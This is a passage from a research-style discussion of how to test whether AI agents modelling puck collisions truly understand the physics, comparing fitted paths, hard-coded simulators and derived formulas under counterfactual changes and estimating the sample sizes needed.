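| Steady push adding 0.4 m/s each second after the collision | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Wall 0.9 metres ahead, with a restitution of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

An unedited fitted path always gives the values in the first row. It is wrong by 0.6 metres for each puck when only the second puck is heavier, but right when both are heavier. A fair test therefore has to include both changes that affect the result and changes that don't. The announcement in step 5 also has to include the wall's restitution.

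A simulator can fail in the same way. Its contact rule might set the speeds to 0.2 and 1.8 whenever the pucks touch, because those are the speeds in the video. Such a program holds a state, takes small steps and detects the collision, but changing a puck's mass has no effect on the speeds. A derived formula that calculates the two speeds from the masses and the restitution would respond correctly to that change.

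Step 5 tests different things depending on who makes the change. If a researcher edits one number in the finished program, the test measures the program, and a fitted path usually fails because it has no mass to edit. If the agent revises its own program without new footage, the test comes closer to measuring the model's understanding. An agent that first drew a curve might redraw it after correctly predicting that the lighter puck will now bounce back.

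If the agents that chose to simulate in step 2 also make better predictions when every agent has to use formulas, their choice would be a sign of understanding. If they predict better only when they can simulate, the simulator was a better tool, but choosing it revealed little about the model.

Such a test needs many scenes. If simulators gave the right prediction after 70% of changes and direct functions after 50%, a study would need about 93 independent results per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Repeated attempts at one scene would provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different scenes, because they tend to share mistakes.

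Parts of this test already exist. *PhysCodeGym* checks how programs respond to changed conditions, but it covers only programs that use a solver. Liang and colleagues point out that code lets researchers vary friction or mass while keeping the layout fixed, which could show whether an error comes from the starting state or from the contacts.

The nearest thing to a comparison of the methods comes from two systems that answered questions about CLEVRER videos. On counterfactual questions, the derived formulas in *PhysMind* and the simulator in *Asking the World* scored about one percentage point apart. The two groups ran the tests separately, and the researchers, not the agents, chose the methods. Still, the scores are no evidence that simulating step by step works better for such questions than using a formula based on the right law.
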